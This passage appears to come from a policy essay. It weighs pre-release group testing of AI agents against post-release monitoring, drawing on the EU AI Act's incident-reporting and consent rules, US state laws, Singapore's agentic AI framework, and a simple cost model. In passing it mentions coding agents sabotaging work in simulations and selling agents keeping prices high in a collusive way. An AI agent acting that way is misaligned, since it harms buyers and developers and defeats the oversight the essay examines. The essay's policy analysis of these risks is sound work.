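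Providers must also report serious incidents. *Article 73*, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, usually gives them 15 days from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A cascade that doubled every two hours could double 24 times in two days, so these reports will come too late to stop it, though they can help to prevent the next one. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious injury, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to infrastructure, property or the environment, which probably excludes thousands of shoppers each overpaying by £8.

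#### When the duties start

None of these duties has practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and require them to be tested. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The monitoring and reporting duties are in a different chapter from the postponed sections, so some copies of the Act still give August 2, 2026 as their starting date. According to the European Commission's explanation of the proposed delay, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), duties outside the postponed sections may formally apply but bind nobody while no system counts as high-risk. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives December 2027 and August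 2028 as the dates for incident reporting.

Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits ordinary software better than agents, because an agent with a growing memory can change its behaviour without any change in design.

Companies also lack some of the instructions they need. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first duties take effect. It consulted on draft guidance for incident reports in September 2025 but had not published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers changes up to July 2026.

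Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to evaluate those models for serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission published a template for the incident reports in November 2025. These duties concern individual models, so they don't require testing how products from several companies behave together.

#### The criticism that the Act looks backwards

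Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies too much on reports that companies make before release. Such a report can be accurate when the company writes it but fail to cover what the agent does later, with new tools or in a new setting. The criticism is slightly unfair because Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting data. But the provider holds that data and can generally use periodic reports to meet its duty to keep regulators informed.

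They also say that governing groups of agents requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single company can obtain. As a first step, they suggest using the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to pool the information already collected under the Act. The July amendments gave the office new powers over some systems built on those models, including the power to order a company to give it access and to keep data. But the office may use information it collects this way only to enforce the AI Act. Prices that suggested collusion might therefore never reach the competition authority that could act on them.

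The office also has limited staff and time. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 employees in late 2025, in six units, some of which do unrelated work. METR, whose work is much narrower, had 30. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. In the model above, that delay would raise *f* even if the office's analysis were perfect.

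### American and Singaporean rules

The closest American rules are state laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety protocols, testing procedures, regular audits and a process for reporting incidents. According to Matias and Zhang, it also gives guidance on when a developer should not release a model, and creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. They object that the law covers models based on the money and computing power spent on training them. An agent built on a smaller model can be dangerous because of its tools, its independence or where people use it.

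California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that both state laws may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

The Singapore government's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, deals with groups of agents more directly. It warns that agents working together can produce unpredictable results and cascading effects. It recommends testing them together as well as separately, releasing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards.

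None of these rules lets a company skip a required test because it plans to monitor. But the binding rules don't expressly require a company to test its agents with other companies' agents. A company could therefore comply with all of them by testing each agent alone and monitoring how the agents behave together, which is what the strong form of the proposal recommends.

### The consent of those exposed

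Under EU law, a company must obtain participants' informed consent before it tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions ahead of release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*. The article doesn't apply to ordinary use after release. A company might therefore need consent from 500 people for a trial of its hiring agent but not, under this article, from five million people who deal with the finished product. This difference makes sense if earlier tests have already removed the faults they could find, but less sense if the company skipped those tests and is relying on the five million to reveal the faults.

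Consent is also difficult to obtain when agents interact. The owner of a shopping agent can agree to its terms, but the seller it deals with has not agreed to them. If two selling agents keep the price of a kettle at £30, a person who walks into the shop without an agent also pays £30, without having agreed to anything. A company could have its agent ask each counterparty for consent, but another agent might accept without its principal knowing, which would hardly count as informed consent.

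Deployers can still treat people more fairly without asking everyone, by announcing that a release is experimental, limiting it to customers who have volunteered, and setting money aside to compensate outsiders. A small release also limits the total harm. If a marketplace with a million shoppers lets 1% of them use a new agent, a fault that overcharges each user by £8 costs £80,000 instead of £8 million. The operator should keep monitoring closely as it admits more agents, since some faults appear only in large populations.

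### The missing population and the unwitting public

The best argument for replacing group tests with monitoring is that, in the open setting, nobody can assemble the real population of agents beforehand. If a simulation has only a 2% chance of finding a particular fault (*s* = 0.02), even the weak monitor for the cascade does better, since it prevents 9% of the harm. In the earlier example, the test would add only about £7,300 of value, so spending £80,000 on it would be wasteful.

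This argument depends on *s* being small for the particular fault, and an unknown population doesn't guarantee that. Simulations very unlike any real market still exposed the coding agents' sabotage and the shopping agents' habit of accepting the first offer. The argument is much stronger for faults that depend on a rare combination of products or on thousands of agents. It is weak inside a single company, which can bring its own agents together whenever it likes.

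An unknown population also makes monitoring harder. If the operator of the cascade monitor can see only a fifth of the interactions, and *q* falls proportionally, to 0.18, the monitor prevents 1.8% of the harm instead of 9%. That is slightly worse than the test with a 2% chance of success. When both numbers are this low, the developer should consider limiting what the agents can do, for example by capping their payments, or not releasing them yet.

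The best argument against replacing testing with monitoring is that it tests the agents on the public. People outside the company suffer the harm that *f* measures, usually without having agreed to it, while the company saves the cost of the test. Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that every release exposes the public to some faults, because tests miss many of them. With *s* at 0.3, testing would miss seven faults in ten.

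That reply justifies exposing people to faults that a reasonable test would have missed, but not to the other three, which the company could have found at a cost lower than the harm. A company that wants to skip a group test should therefore have to show its estimates of *s*, *q* and *f* to someone who doesn't profit from the release, such as the marketplace's other users or a regulator. If it has never tried a small group test, it has little basis for claiming that *s* is low.
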